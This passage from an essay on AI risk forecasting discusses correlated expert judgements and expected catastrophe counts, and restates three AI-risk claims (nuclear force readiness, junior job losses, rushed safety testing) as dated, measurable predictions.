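independent ones. With 68 experts and a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, the panel is worth about three. Showing experts one another's reasons can correct misunderstandings, but it can also make their errors more alike.

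Unlike the 2019 article, the study set thresholds and a date, so reality can eventually test it. Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5%. The expected number of catastrophes by September 2030 is therefore at least

18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1

One disaster could count under several headings. If none has happened by then, the estimates will look too high, but that won't refute them, because the risks are linked and all of them could fail to occur even if the estimates were right. New precautions might also have prevented some of them.

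### Predictions that could fail

A testable prediction includes a mechanism, something to measure, a date, a comparison and a result that would count against it. The table restates three of the 2019 examples this way. The thresholds are judgements, and others could set them differently as long as they do so before seeing the results.

| | Insecure nuclear forces | Job losses | Safety sacrificed to competition |
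|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | China fears that AI will find its mobile missiles, so it keeps them ready to fire | Companies give AI work that junior staff would have done | Developers shorten tests to launch before a rival |
| Indicator | Share of mobile missiles that carry warheads in peacetime | Number of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs | Days that outside testers have with a finished model before release |
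| Date | End of 2030 | End of 2028 | Releases in 2027 and 2028 |
| Comparison | Missiles in silos, whose locations are already known | Similar companies that bought AI at least two years later | The same developer's releases when no rival is about to launch |
| Predicted result | At least 25%, and a higher share than in silos | At least 5% fewer | At least 25% fewer days |
| Counts against it | Less than 10%, or a share no higher than in silos | Less than 2% fewer, or an equal gap before the companies bought AI | Less than 10% fewer days |

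The nuclear version tests only whether fear of AI changes how China keeps its weapons, because wars are too rare to test the rest. The Federation of American Scientists could estimate the share of missiles with warheads mounted, and a rise to 25% from almost nothing today would be a clear change. If China armed its mobile and silo-based missiles equally, a general increase in readiness would be a better explanation than fear of AI. Because of China's secrecy, outsiders might not notice that it had mounted the warheads.

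For jobs, comparing companies that bought AI with those that didn't requires records of which companies bought it, which the American payroll study lacked. Even with those records, the comparison could understate AI's effect if early buyers took customers from their rivals, because the rivals would then cut junior jobs too. Researchers should therefore also check total junior employment in each industry.

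OpenAI's hurried tests of GPT-4o fit the safety prediction well. But people remember that case because it fits, so it can't replace a count of all releases. The leading developers now release models every few weeks, so two years should provide dozens of cases. A small upgrade needs less testing than a new model, so researchers would have to compare releases of similar importance. Developers would also have to publish how many days testers had, and a regulator could require them to do so.
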